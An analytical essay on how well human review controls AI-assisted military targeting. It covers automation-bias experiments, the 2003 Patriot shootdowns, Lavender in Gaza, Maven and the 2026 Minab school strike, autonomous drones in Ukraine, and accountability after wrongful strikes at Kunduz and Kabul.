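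More time helps only if reviewers have something to check. Holbrook's participants could take as long as they liked, but the mark they had to remember had disappeared, and they deferred to the robot in most disagreements. In the easier aircraft rounds, cadets could compare the picture with a guide. An officer who sees only the label "rocket launcher" and a score of 0.93 gains little from an extra ten minutes, but an officer with live drone video could use that time to look for pipes.

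Automation can reduce the workload without recommending a target. Cummings and Guerlain expected an operator to manage up to 128 missiles, too many for anyone to search for those with enough fuel and the right warhead. They therefore let the computer find the usable missiles but removed the ranked suggestions from the next prototype, leaving the operator to choose. The drawback is that operators depend on the computer's filter and cannot consider an option it leaves out. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that an AI system can narrow the options long before a commander realises there was a choice to make.

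Descriptions of a system's reliability also affect reviewers. The aircraft experiments described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for advisers described as well tested, while whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But both kinds of adviser were right equally often, so the label gave cadets no information about accuracy. Their behaviour would be sensible if the description were accurate, which means an army that exaggerated its test results could mislead careful officers in the same way.

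Reliable software can make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose engineers cut the share of wrong proposals from 10% to 2%, and reviewers relax so much that they catch 10% of the errors instead of 50%. Of 1,000 proposals, 20 would be wrong and reviewers would approve 18 of those, down from 50 with the worse software. But they would prevent only two wrong strikes, also down from 50. An army could not assume that human review would remain as valuable when the software improved.

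The aircraft experiments and Holbrook's simulations used advice that was correct about half the time or entirely random. If Lyell and Coiera's finding applies to targeting, people reviewing a system that is correct 98% of the time could be less alert than these participants.

Explanations also change behaviour, though not always for the better. In *Black Box Warfare*, giving participants more detailed information removed the gap between their willingness to approve the AI's strikes and their willingness to approve those of human officers. The paper says this produced more thoughtful evaluations, but higher approval is an improvement only if the additional targets are genuine. A review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. "Six tubes visible on the vehicle" would accurately explain why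 the software flagged the lorry, and it could easily persuade a reviewer to approve the strike.

### Rejecting correct advice

Reviewers who reject everything would catch every error but make the software useless. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets as launchers and is wrong about 100 of them. If reviewers catch half of those errors and wrongly reject 20% of the 900 real launchers, they would approve strikes on 720 launchers and 50 wrong targets. The army might then lose soldiers to some of the 180 launchers it left alone.

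The harm from algorithm aversion depends on what the machine recommends. A reviewer who distrusts the software tends to protect civilians when it proposes strikes, but can get them killed when it warns that an aircraft is an airliner, as happened with the USS Vincennes. An army that trained its staff simply to distrust AI could reduce one kind of wrongful strike while increasing another.

Kahn and colleagues report that aversion was much more common than automation bias. By their count, cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. If so, whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them better at accepting good advice.

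These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Kahn and colleagues say they included only trials in which the AI's advice contradicted the first answer, and they analysed 516 trials for the cadets. But 236 cadets completed five easier rounds each, and about 44% of rounds included AI advice, so only about 520 trials included any advice, whether or not it contradicted the first answer. The same calculation for the public gives about 1,580 trials, and the analysis included 1,592. The count therefore seems to include people who had the right answer, received AI advice that matched it and understandably kept it. Kahn and colleagues caution that people may have kept an answer because they were confident in it, not because they distrusted the AI.

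The Israeli experiments are better evidence of aversion among soldiers, because they varied the source of the information. They do not show how often aversion leads people to reject a correct target.

### Ways to improve checking

One possible remedy is to show people information without recommending an action. Cummings and Guerlain cite an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice forming on their aircraft. Pilots with a decision aid did better than those without one when its advice was right, and worse when it was wrong. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that designers should display only the aircraft's condition, not a recommended action, unless the aid is perfectly reliable. For targeting, this might mean showing an analyst the sensor images before any label, although that would lose some of the speed that makes the software attractive.

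Another option is to ask people to judge for themselves before they see the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues, who reduced overtrust in a task about planning healthy meals with techniques that make people think analytically. They suggest that a period of deliberation before the advice, or giving advice only on request, might also help with decisions to kill. But the participants in Holbrook's experiment had already committed to an answer, and most still abandoned it when the robot disagreed. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so an initial judgement may have helped somewhat, but it clearly did not solve the problem.

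An initial judgement could be more useful if disagreement with the software prompted a search for more evidence. If an analyst saw a lorry and the software labelled it a launcher, the strike could wait until someone had looked at the vehicle from another angle. A second reviewer would also help, but only if their errors were largely independent of the first reviewer's. If two reviewers each caught half of the errors independently, 25 of the original 100 would remain. If both relied on the same image and the same label, the number could stay close to 50.

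The evidence that training helps is encouraging but indirect. Among Horowitz and Kahn's participants who had done badly in practice, about half of the answer changes made by those who knew little about AI were improvements, compared with nearly 70% for those who knew most. People who got every practice round right also changed their answers less often, after 18% of the AI's recommendations, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. An army might therefore gain as much from teaching analysts to recognise vehicles as from teaching them how neural networks work.

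Reliance was highest among people with a moderate background in AI, so a short introduction to AI could increase reliance. But this finding compares different people and does not show how a course would affect someone who took it. A convincing test would randomly assign soldiers to different kinds of training, then measure how many wrong targets they approved and how many valid ones they rejected.

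*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, recommends qualification standards to ensure users understand a system. It also draws on the history of Airbus and Boeing to show that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots, so training is unlikely to make up for a bad display. An army could test training and display together by adding known civilian vehicles to its analysts' queue during exercises and counting how many they approved as targets.

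### What simulations leave out

Experiments on online volunteers can show that people are capable of a mistake, but not how often soldiers make it in war. Holbrook and colleagues say their memory task does not resemble real military procedures and was not especially stressful. They suspect that danger would make people more inclined to trust a machine, but it might equally make them fall back on their own first impression.

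The cadets had military training but no careers as officers. They spent a median of 12 minutes on the survey and earned very little course credit. A targeting officer may work with the same system for weeks, grow tired, lose friends and face a commander who wants more targets. The officer can also telephone another analyst or ask a lawyer, which the participants could not do.

People may also behave more carefully when they know researchers are watching. Another reader of Schneier on Security made this point about the Israeli experiments, contrasting their results with reports that operators in Gaza approved some targets in as little as 20 seconds.

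The advisers in the aircraft task and in Holbrook's simulations followed scripts, and participants could not question them. A language model such as Claude can answer an officer's doubts at length, and its answers might expose a weak recommendation or make it more persuasive.

Most of these experiments also test individuals, whereas armies make targeting decisions as organisations. Kahn and colleagues point out that official procedures could instruct staff to trust software more than its accuracy justifies. An officer who followed those procedures could approve wrong targets without any personal bias towards machines, and better training would not fix the procedures.

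## What combat use has shown about human control

Combat shows how trained staff use real weapons, but nobody controls the conditions as researchers do when they give volunteers false advice and count their mistakes. The force that made a mistake also usually holds most of the evidence, so the sources are very uneven. Britain published its inquiry into one of the cases below, while others depend on anonymous officers or on one side's account.

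| Case | What people decided | What they had to go on | Time | Chance to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot and British Tornado, 2003 | To fire at a radar track | A missile symbol and no friendly signal | About a minute | Yes, until launch |
| Patriot and US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | To make the launchers ready | A false missile track | Very short | Gone once the launchers were ready |
| Lavender, from 2023 (officers' account) | To approve attacks on people the software had marked | The software's output | As little as 20 seconds | Yes, before the strike |
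| School in Minab, 2026 | To strike a site on a target list | A record years out of date | A day or two for the last review | Yes, several times |
| Drone in Zaporizhzhia, 2026 (Ukrainian account) | To send the drone to a petrol station | Unknown | Unknown | Apparently none at the end |

In every case except the last, people clearly had the power to prevent the attack.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

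On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both of its crew. The British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the battery's computer had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The classification rules were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world, and the board thought they should have been based on what Iraq was known to have.

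The system meant to identify friendly aircraft did not catch the mistake. The Tornado did not answer the battery's signal, probably because its equipment had lost power, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler backup mode. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a neighbouring unit's links and had a poorer picture of the airspace than usual.

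The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado. They had the authority to wait, but lacked anything that might have given them a reason to. According to the board, the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board also concluded that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

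Within two days a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot, believing an enemy was about to shoot, fired a missile at the radar. Nobody died. On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) reports that crews had since begun keeping their launchers on standby as a precaution, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready. On 2 April the screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers brought to ready. The system was still in auto-fire mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. In Scharre's account, nobody gave a separate order to fire.

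The precaution had added a human step without changing what the computer would do after it. The officer may have thought of the order as preparation, but it removed the last thing stopping the software from launching. The two classification errors also differed. Narrower rules for identifying anti-radiation missiles might have saved the Tornado, but they would not have helped White, whose aircraft the system classified as a ballistic missile.

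In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It found that batteries had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatening the areas they defended, and that these engagements had almost certainly succeeded. So the automation did the job the army had bought it for, but two of the eleven engagements still brought down allied aircraft. The board criticised the system's largely automatic operation and called for more operator involvement, which it said would require new software, displays and training.

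It also explained why such errors were likely. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over a month, and the region had about 60 Patriot batteries, so the batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If the system misclassified one observation in a million, it would still have made several dangerous errors in a short war. A 3,000-trial test of the kind described earlier would almost never reveal such a rare fault.

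### Lavender in Gaza

The Patriot crews had to decide whether an object in the sky was a missile. Israeli officers using Lavender had to decide whether a particular person belonged to an armed group, which is much harder to establish from sensor data.

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers in *+972 Magazine*. They told him that the army's Lavender software had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the early weeks of the war. After staff checked a sample of several hundred and found the software right about 90% of the time, the army gave officers broad permission to adopt its lists. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man.

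If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people. This is not an estimate of deaths, since the army did not attack everyone on the list. The error rate is also uncertain, because Abraham's account does not explain how the checkers established who was a militant. If they relied on the same intelligence as the software, they could have repeated its mistakes.

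The officers said the software sometimes marked police, civil defence workers or militants' relatives because their communications resembled those of militants. It could also mark someone who had acquired a militant's old phone. Confirming that the target was a man would catch these errors only when the person marked was a woman. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could check all 37,000 names this way in a little over 200 hours, but the list would remain almost as inaccurate as before.

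A strike could go wrong even when the target had been correctly identified. Another program alerted officers when a marked man entered his home, but hours could pass before the bomb fell. Sources told Abraham that the target had sometimes left by then, and the strike killed only his family or neighbours. They also said that the army had allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a junior militant, a limit that people had set and better software would not have changed.

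The Israeli military rejected this account. It told the *Guardian*, which published the interviews at the same time, that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army could attack, and said analysts examined each target independently.

Evidence that emerged later supports parts of each account. The *Guardian* found a recording of a 2023 lecture in which the head of data science at an Israeli intelligence unit described using machine learning during the 2021 fighting in Gaza to find new Hamas commanders from the patterns of known ones. This is hard to reconcile with the broad form of the denial, although the speaker also insisted that people made the decisions. In December 2024 the *New York Times* reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023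 had let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack that day, but said it followed the law.

Neither report establishes how long officers spent on each target. The army could answer that by publishing the times at which officers received and approved each of Lavender's recommendations, and the share they rejected. It has not done so, and the 20-second figure remains an allegation, though a specific one from someone who said he did the work.

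### Targeting at scale in Iran

The United States has been more open about using AI to choose targets. In the war with Iran, US forces planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, software built by Palantir. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes how the system combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, suggests targets and helps staff choose munitions. Work that once took hours or days can take minutes.

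*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that 13,000 targets were hit within a month, or more than 400 a day. In testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, Stanley (2026) presented the war as proof of the Pentagon's approach and reported that daily AI data consumption had risen eightfold.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (CENTCOM), has said that people make the final decisions to use force, according to moderators at a Council on Foreign Relations panel. There is no public evidence against this, though Maven may already have narrowed their options. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that even the committee's leaders did not know how the military was using AI against Iran, so Congress was poorly placed to examine this.

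### How a school stayed on the target list

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the war, at least one US Tomahawk missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that between 170 and 264 pupils were present, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, and Iranian state media reported 182.

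The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and commercial satellite images showed that this had changed. A Washington Post analysis, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), dates the school's separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. US databases still listed the site as military.

At least one analyst had noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a digital tool with no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the entry. The main database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in corrections, and its replacement is years late.

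The US military had almost seven years to correct this mistake, compared with the minute available to the Patriot crew. It also had a last opportunity just before the war. Albergotti's sources say reviewers would normally look over planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and could request a computer comparison of old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone requested one for Minab. A separate process for vetting the intelligence behind a target is optional, and The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether CENTCOM used it.

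Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed alerts that the intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the alerts were part of the software that staff used to develop targets.

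The alerts make it harder to defend the strike as a reasonable mistake, even though they did not reveal that the building was a school. They warned commanders that the file was old and needed checking, and checking would have been easy. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, Albergotti notes. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) considers the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions. Commanders may have come to regard the alert as routine if hundreds of the first thousand targets carried it, but nobody has published how many did.

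*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays Bloomberg's finding that Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian harm staff, whose job was to look for such problems, by about 90%. CENTCOM's team had gone from ten people to one, and no civilian harm official reviewed the site before the strike.

### What AI contributed at Minab

Early reports conflicted on AI's part in this. In March, former officials told Albergotti that people were to blame. They said the compound was a fixed target that had probably been on a human-built list for years, whereas the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets. They thought software might well have detected the new walls that analysts missed.

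Bloomberg's September investigation, which drew on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry, gave AI a larger role. It reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Erfan's summary lists overreliance on AI as one of several causes, along with the old intelligence and the staff cuts. The headline says the Pentagon blamed AI for the strike, which overstates the evidence in the article.

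The two accounts are compatible. Analysts could have left a false entry in the database, and Maven could then have put the site forward because of it. Some CENTCOM staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but nobody had built that check into it. In the laboratory cases, people abandoned a correct answer because a machine disagreed, whereas at Minab people may not have reached an answer of their own.

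Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that no evidence showed its software was to blame. Accounts of Claude's role differ. The Decoder writes that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents. No public evidence shows what, if anything, Claude did with the file on Minab.

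*U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (The Yeshiva World, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that CENTCOM, the Pentagon and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now reassess old intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. These changes address the failure at Minab, but Maven cannot correct the official databases. A person must still fix a wrong entry, or the same error may recur in another operation.

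The upgrade's value also depends on how accurately the software identifies objects in images. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing that Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, and under 30% in poor conditions, compared with 84% for human analysts. The software has probably improved since, but an analyst who assumes that the new check will catch every school would repeat the assumption that staff reportedly made in February.

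Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that many of the civilian deaths he studied began with a false assumption that nobody challenged. In his view, AI that copies existing procedures can speed up such errors. He also said that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm and so do not get them.

### The inquiry nobody has published

Michigan Public (2026) reported that by 11 March a preliminary US assessment had found American forces at fault and the military had opened a formal investigation. The investigation's staff interviewed people involved in the strike, and Cohen's sources say the investigator submitted findings to CENTCOM in April. CENTCOM then restricted the findings to a handful of officers, so commanders still bombing Iran might have been unable to use them.

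After a notable strike, the Defense Intelligence Agency almost always conducts a full review of the satellite images and other intelligence, but by early July nobody had asked it to do so for Minab. A US official told CNN that the formal investigation was meant to replace this review, and that investigators needed more time because the failures went back years. Another of CNN's sources said that both could have been done at the same time.

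In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed Bloomberg's reporting that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold back the nearly finished Minab school report until at least after the 3 November elections. The Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November, according to O'Connor. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, though Cooper has testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

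The public therefore knows about the chain of errors mostly from leaks. Several news organisations have independently reported that the intelligence was old, and satellite images support this. The claims about bypassed warnings and reliance on Maven depend on unnamed officials, some of whom may want to shift blame to other people or software.

*UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission concluded on 17 September that US forces had aimed at the school building, and rejected the idea that a missile aimed at the neighbouring base had gone astray. That doesn't mean the forces knew it was a school. The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. This is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would use, and no court has considered the case.

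The day before, witnesses at a congressional hearing had warned that human approval may not ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* appears to list the witnesses for this hearing. They came from human rights groups, a think tank, a governance institute and a university, and none represented the Pentagon or Palantir. The commission put Abraham's article on Lavender into the record. The witnesses offered informed criticism, but the hearing could not establish what had happened at Minab because nobody who had taken part in the strike testified.

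Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, one of the witnesses, has argued that operators have so little time to review each target that mistakes are inevitable. This is plausible for the campaign as a whole. A lack of time explains why nobody rechecked the Minab entry in the last days of February, but not why the entry had been wrong since the 2010s.

### Drones that finish an attack alone

Commanders at Minab had several chances to stop the strike, but in Ukraine, armies are buying drones whose operators may be unable to stop an attack in its final seconds. Many small attack drones carry a camera, and the pilot steers by its video until impact. A pilot who sees a child beside the target can turn the drone away at the last moment if the radio link works, but jamming often cuts the link just as the drone gets close.

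Suppose a drone with a last-mile module is 500 metres from a truck when its pilot marks the truck on the screen. At 25 metres per second, the drone will hit after 20 seconds. If jamming cuts the link after five seconds and a bus pulls up beside the truck after ten, the pilot can neither see the bus nor stop the drone. A human still made the decision to attack the truck, but nobody can call off the strike in its last 15 seconds.

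Kateryna Bondar's 2025 report for CSIS found that modules that let software finish an attack after the pilot marks the target could raise the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to about 70–80%. They may also benefit civilians somewhat, because a manually flown drone that loses its link can crash anywhere. An army could reduce the risk to civilians by letting the software finish an attack only when the pilot has marked the target from very close range, or when no civilians are nearby.

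Some drones may search for their own targets. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that both sides were using drones increasingly able to fly, find targets and strike with little human control. But Matviyuk, a Ukrainian developer quoted by Air Force Times, said that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged. Pilots therefore remain in charge partly because automatic targeting performs poorly, and that may improve.

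On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) cites Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage. They concluded that operators had directed the drone to the station, that its software chose a target on the final approach, and that the drone missed the target and hit the ground nearby.

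If the account is right, software selected the object to attack, so the drone fits the definition of an autonomous weapon. Headlines called it fully autonomous, including *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), but people seem to have chosen the place, a petrol station in a city, where civilians are almost certain to be. The decision that put civilians in danger was therefore largely the operators', and a perfectly accurate drone might have killed them too.

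The physical evidence is unusually good. Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that investigators recovered an Nvidia computing module and unencrypted object-recognition code. The code can show which kinds of object the software was looking for, but on its own it may not show whether an operator still had a working link or could have intervened. All the investigators worked for or with one side in the war, although Kramer reported *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* from Zaporizhzhia.

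Ukraine has apparently gone further against soldiers. A drone manufacturer told New Scientist that about two years earlier it had sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that two Russian soldiers died and describes the mission as a one-off. Under that instruction, only the choice of area protected civilians or soldiers trying to surrender. The evidence for the mission comes from the manufacturer, which has a commercial interest in drones.

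Reports of drone swarms also need careful reading. Firstpost's *Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how to attack Russian military* relays a Wall Street Journal account of three drones that flew towards a Russian position and decided together when to strike. People had already chosen the position. Leaving the timing to software affects how long anyone has to call off the attack, but choosing the timing is a much smaller decision than choosing the victims.

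### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Many articles date the first attack by an autonomous weapon to Libya in 2020, based on a few sentences in a March 2021 report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya. The panel wrote that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had pursued retreating fighters and convoys with drones and with "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a Turkish loitering munition. It added that these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

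The panel had good evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, including photographs of wreckage. It did not report any specific case in which a Kargu-2 had selected a target by itself, or say that one had killed anyone. The passage may describe the weapon's capabilities rather than how it was used, and its users may have flown it by hand. STM's chief executive later said the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button, although the company had earlier advertised its autonomous capabilities.

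The wreckage could not have shown whether a person or a program aimed the drone, since the debris would be much the same either way. Investigators would have needed the drone's software settings, recordings of its radio traffic or testimony from its crew. None of these is public, so the Libyan case provides evidence that the weapon had reached a battlefield but almost none about human control.

### Attacks that people stopped

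Human doubt has also prevented disasters. On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when the computers showed five American missiles approaching. He had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. Ground radar had not confirmed the launch, and he thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, so he reported a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as missile launches.

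Unlike the Patriot crew, Petrov had a second source of information that he knew was independent of the first, and a reason to find the computer's warning odd. Other people might have stopped a Soviet response even if he had passed the warning on, so nobody can say that he alone prevented a war.

On 20 March 2011, British Tornados armed with conventional missiles flew from England to strike a target in Libya. Britain's Ministry of Defence announced the next day that the crews had learned of civilians in the target area as they approached and had not launched their weapons. The crews could call off the strike because this information reached them while the missiles were still on board.

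An officer can also rightly doubt that a target is hostile and still be unable to stop the strike. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, David Carlson was commanding the USS Sides, a nearby American warship. He had been watching the same aircraft and, as he wrote the following year, had concluded that it was not a threat. He had no control over the Vincennes' missiles and did not manage to share his assessment in time.

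Few cases are on record of a person cancelling a strike that would have been wrong. A wrongful strike leaves bodies, wreckage and sometimes video, which can lead to an inquiry, but a cancelled strike may leave only a line in a classified log. The person who cancels it often never learns whether the target was civilian, so the decision may look like a missed opportunity. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false in 1983, became widely known only in the 1990s. He said his superiors had reprimanded him for failing to fill in the log that night.

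Human review can look worse than it is because wrongful strikes that go ahead are more likely to become known than those that reviewers stop. Suppose analysts stop 40 wrongful strikes and miss ten. If journalists discover eight of the ten and one of the 40, eight of the nine known cases will be failures, although the analysts caught 80% of the errors. Review can also look better than it is, because armed forces choose which cancelled strikes to publicise. The Israeli military, for example, has released footage of pilots calling off attacks because civilians were present. Such footage proves that pilots can call off an attack, but not that they often do.

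Minab shows another reason why good judgement can go unrecorded. The analyst correctly identified the school in 2019, and the note would be a well-known success if anyone had connected the tool containing it to the target list. An army that wanted to know how often its people catch mistakes could record every rejected target and the reason, then have independent analysts re-examine random samples of both rejections and approvals.

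## What happens after a wrongful strike

Suppose the army accepts that its weapon killed an innocent lorry driver. Someone could still appeal against the decision to treat him as a target, and an investigation could establish what happened. Anyone at fault could be punished, and the driver's family could be compensated with money or other help. The army could also change its software or procedures to prevent a repeat.

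Any of these can happen without the others. An army might pay the driver's family without investigating the strike, or fix the software without ever telling them why he died. Only an appeal that succeeded before impact could have helped the driver.

### Appealing before a strike

People rarely get to appeal, because they seldom know they are targets. In the summer of 2016, five strikes landed near Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist reporting from rebel-held Syria. Two hit his news organisation's office, and another destroyed its vehicle and overturned the pick-up truck he was sitting in. He concluded from these strikes that the United States had put him on a list of terrorists it could kill.

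In March 2017 Kareem sued the government. Lawfare's *Judicial Review of Decisions to Kill American Citizens Under the AUMF* identifies his co-plaintiff as Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist. Kareem wanted the courts to order his removal from the list or, failing that, to make the government give him notice and a chance to respond. A judge dismissed Zaidan's claims in 2018 but let three of Kareem's go ahead.

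Kareem then asked whether the United States had targeted him, on what evidence and by what process. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, which allows it to withhold evidence if disclosing it could endanger national security. Officials argued that people who learned they were on a list of targets could change their behaviour to escape, and that even confirming the government held information about someone might expose its sources.

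Judge Rosemary Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia opened her opinion in *Kareem v. Haspel* by asking what right could be more essential than due process before the government takes a life. She still dismissed the case in September 2019 because the state secrets privilege is absolute once the government has properly invoked it. Kareem had suggested letting security-cleared lawyers see the evidence, as they can in criminal trials, but Collyer replied that those rules apply only when the government prosecutes someone. If the government had charged Kareem with terrorism, it would have had to disclose the evidence relevant to his defence or drop the charges.

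The appeals court rejected the case for a different reason. Henderson (2021), in *Kareem v. Haspel*, wrote that Kareem had not plausibly shown that the United States carried out any of the strikes or that any of them targeted him in particular. Several air forces were bombing the area, other people were with him, and the Syrian government had its own reasons to attack a news outlet sympathetic to the rebels. He therefore lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case. The court did not decide whether the privilege applied or whether the government could kill a citizen without a hearing. The Supreme Court declined to review the case that November, according to Reprieve's *US Supreme Court rejects journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem’s ‘kill list’ lawsuit* (2021).

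The appeals court's view of the evidence was reasonable, since near misses were common around Aleppo in 2016. But the government held any evidence that could have settled the question, and a plaintiff with a stronger case would probably have faced the privilege anyway. FindLaw reports that Judge Patricia Millett called the government's argument an "extraordinary" proposition at the hearing. She did not dissent from the ruling.

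The government had offered to consider a written submission from Kareem. He declined, asking to see the government's information first so that he could rebut it. Such a submission could correct a simple error, such as a mistaken identity, without requiring the government to confirm that a list existed. But people cannot rebut allegations they have not seen, and they would never know whether anyone had read what they sent. Britain partly addresses the first problem in some national security cases by appointing special advocates. These security-cleared lawyers see the secret evidence and argue on the person's behalf, but they generally cannot discuss the evidence with that person.

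An appeal of this kind would not have helped the lorry driver. The weapon targeted a type of vehicle, so his name was not on any list. The nearest equivalent is for civilians to tell an army in advance where they are, so that it can add hospitals and schools to a no-strike list. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity, had done this for its hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan.

### Kunduz in 2015 and Kabul in 2021

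On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship attacked the MSF hospital and killed 42 people. A US military inquiry, published in redacted form the following April, found that the crew had been looking for a Taliban-held building several hundred metres away. They had taken off in a hurry without a proper briefing or the no-strike list, and a fault prevented their aircraft from exchanging data with headquarters. When their coordinates led to an open field, they chose a large building nearby that seemed to fit the description.

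About a minute before firing, the crew read out the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters. Staff there had access to the no-strike list but did not notice the match. Software could have compared the two almost instantly. By the military's timeline, MSF telephoned about 12 minutes into the 29-minute attack, and headquarters understood the mistake only as the firing ended. The attack could still have been stopped at any point in those 17 minutes.

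The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures such as reprimands and removal from command, but brought no criminal charges. General Joseph Votel, who led CENTCOM, said that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict but had not committed war crimes, because the mistakes were unintentional. MSF wanted an international fact-finding commission to investigate, but the American and Afghan governments did not give the required consent.

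The Kabul strike came on 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport. A US team followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, believing its driver was preparing another bombing. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group, and the suspicious containers he loaded held water. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The Pentagon defended the strike until journalists reconstructed Ahmadi's day. It admitted its mistake on 17 September.

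The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, led the inquiry. He found confirmation bias and poor communication but no violation of the law, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody. The team had interpreted ordinary errands as preparations for an attack. Video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch, although Said thought a viewer could easily have missed the child. He recommended assigning someone on the strike team to challenge the identification.

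The Kunduz inquiry identified people who had failed to follow procedures, whereas the team in Kabul had largely followed them but shared a false belief. A wrongful strike by an autonomous weapon could easily resemble the one in Kabul. If the testers, engineers and commander had all done their jobs, an inquiry into the driver's death might find a good deal to change but nobody to punish, which some philosophers would call a responsibility gap.

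Publicity also helped bring about both inquiries. MSF is a famous organisation with its own witnesses, and reporters could visit Ahmadi's family in the capital. A strike that killed a lorry driver in a remote valley might never lead to an inquiry.

### Courts that require an investigation

In *Public Committee Against Torture v. Government* (2006), the Israeli Supreme Court neither banned nor approved in general Israel's policy of killing suspected militants. According to the summary by Barak, Rivlin and Beinisch, the military must examine each case before an attack, an independent investigation must examine it afterwards, and the court can scrutinise the findings. Under the judgment, the investigation should consider how accurately the attackers identified the target, and compensating innocent civilians may be appropriate.

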